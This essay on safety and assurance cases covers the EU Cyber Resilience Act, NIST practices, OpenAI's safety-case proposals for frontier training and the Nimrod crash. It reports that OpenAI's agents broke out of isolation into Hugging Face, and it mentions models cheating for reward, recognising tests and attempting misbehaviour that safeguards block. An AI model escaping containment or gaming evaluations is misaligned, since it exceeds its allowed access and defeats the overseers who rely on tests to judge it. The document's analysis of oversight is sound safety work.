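The EU's Cyber Resilience Act entered into force in December 2024 and applies in stages to hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attack, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or other remedy. From December 11, 2027, when the main requirements apply, manufacturers must assess their products' risks, sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and handle new vulnerabilities throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years.

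A ban on known vulnerabilities alone could reward a company for not looking for them. The Act counters this by also requiring regular security tests, a list of the product's software components and a way for outsiders to report flaws. Other EU laws cover most online services that run only as websites. If the payment company also offered a phone app, the Act would probably apply to the app and the company servers it relies on.

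The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the Secure Software Development Framework, a set of voluntary practices. Version 1.1, from 2022, covers preparing staff and tools, protecting code from tampering, building security into software, and responding to vulnerabilities. It recommends threat modelling, code review, testing, finding the root causes of flaws, and setting criteria for security checks in advance. It doesn't specify a minimum recall or an acceptable level of remaining risk, so a company that follows every practice has good evidence that it worked carefully but still has to argue that its software is safe enough for its customers.

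*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, a 2026 perspective paper by Kasneci and Kasneci of the Technical University of Munich, argues that safety cases should replace or extend evaluations based only on benchmarks. It uses the term "evaluation deception" for results that are valid in a narrow test but that people read as evidence of broader safety. The proposed safety cases would combine benchmark results with attacks by testers, trials over long interactions and with realistic tools, evidence about how people use the system, its incident history, and a statement of the remaining risks. The paper also recommends giving auditors enough access and setting failure thresholds at which a company stops or reverses a release. It presents no new data, so it doesn't show that companies with such cases cause less harm.

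Some AI companies are adopting the idea. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes that companies should have to write structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which an advanced model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

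The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines cover only training, not deployment. They recommend that developers avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether models recognise tests, attack their own isolation systems to find gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior leaders would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. As with the events that stop payouts in the payment example, nobody would have to decide under pressure whether the alert was serious enough to pause the run.

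In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried them out fully, but doubts that even then they would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on a list of risks, because the list may omit an important one. He also wants attempts at misbehaviour to count as incidents even when a safeguard stops them. This seems right, because a blocked attempt is evidence that one layer worked and that the layer before it failed.

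OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to public release. The company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on the model's own behaviour and system controls after release. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it concluded that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone to contain its most capable models. This is OpenAI's account of its own process, and outsiders would have to examine the safety cases to judge whether the arguments are sound.

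OpenAI has since proposed something similar for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability. The level would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without triggering a new assurance case.

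### The Nimrod safety case and confirmation bias

The main objection to assurance cases is that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The people who write a case usually want to release the system, and their task is to argue that it is safe. They may collect favourable results and record the remaining doubts without investigating them.

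The best-known example is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance plane. On September 2, 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who investigated for the British government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely escaped and ignited on a hot-air duct, a hazard the aircraft had carried for years.

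The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. According to Haddon-Cave, the company left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, but presented the work to its customer as complete. He found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. He blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, which led those involved to treat the safety case as a documentation exercise.

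The successful flights were evidence, but they couldn't show that a known type of hazard was harmless, and the air force had added air-to-air refuelling equipment after the aircraft entered service. Kasneci and Kasneci describe a similar danger with AI systems. When people repeatedly see a system work well, their trust in it grows faster than the evidence justifies. A team that has seen a hundred correct AI reviews may stop asking which flaws the reviewer never mentions.

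Defenders of assurance cases reply that an independent person should try to refute the case, and that the company should record every doubt and the reason for closing it. OpenAI's guidelines include pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. In the payment example, the team changed its main claim because the independent reader raised a doubt about fake payment pages. If the team had recorded only supporting evidence, it would have released the service with a false claim.

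The Nimrod case also had an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it supported the safety case without checking it properly. As well as formal independence, the challenger therefore needs time, access to the evidence and the power to delay the release, and shouldn't lose money or standing for using that power. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and focus them on the main risks. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to shift attention away from proving that a system is safe.

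A company can also test its challengers. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest measuring how many planted errors human reviewers detect. The payment company could plant ten faults in a copy of its case, such as a test result from an outdated version or a payout limit that nobody has checked. If the challenger finds only three, its approval of the real case is weak evidence that the case is sound. Finding all ten would be better evidence, but the challenger could still miss about a quarter of similar faults, by the calculation behind the rule of three.
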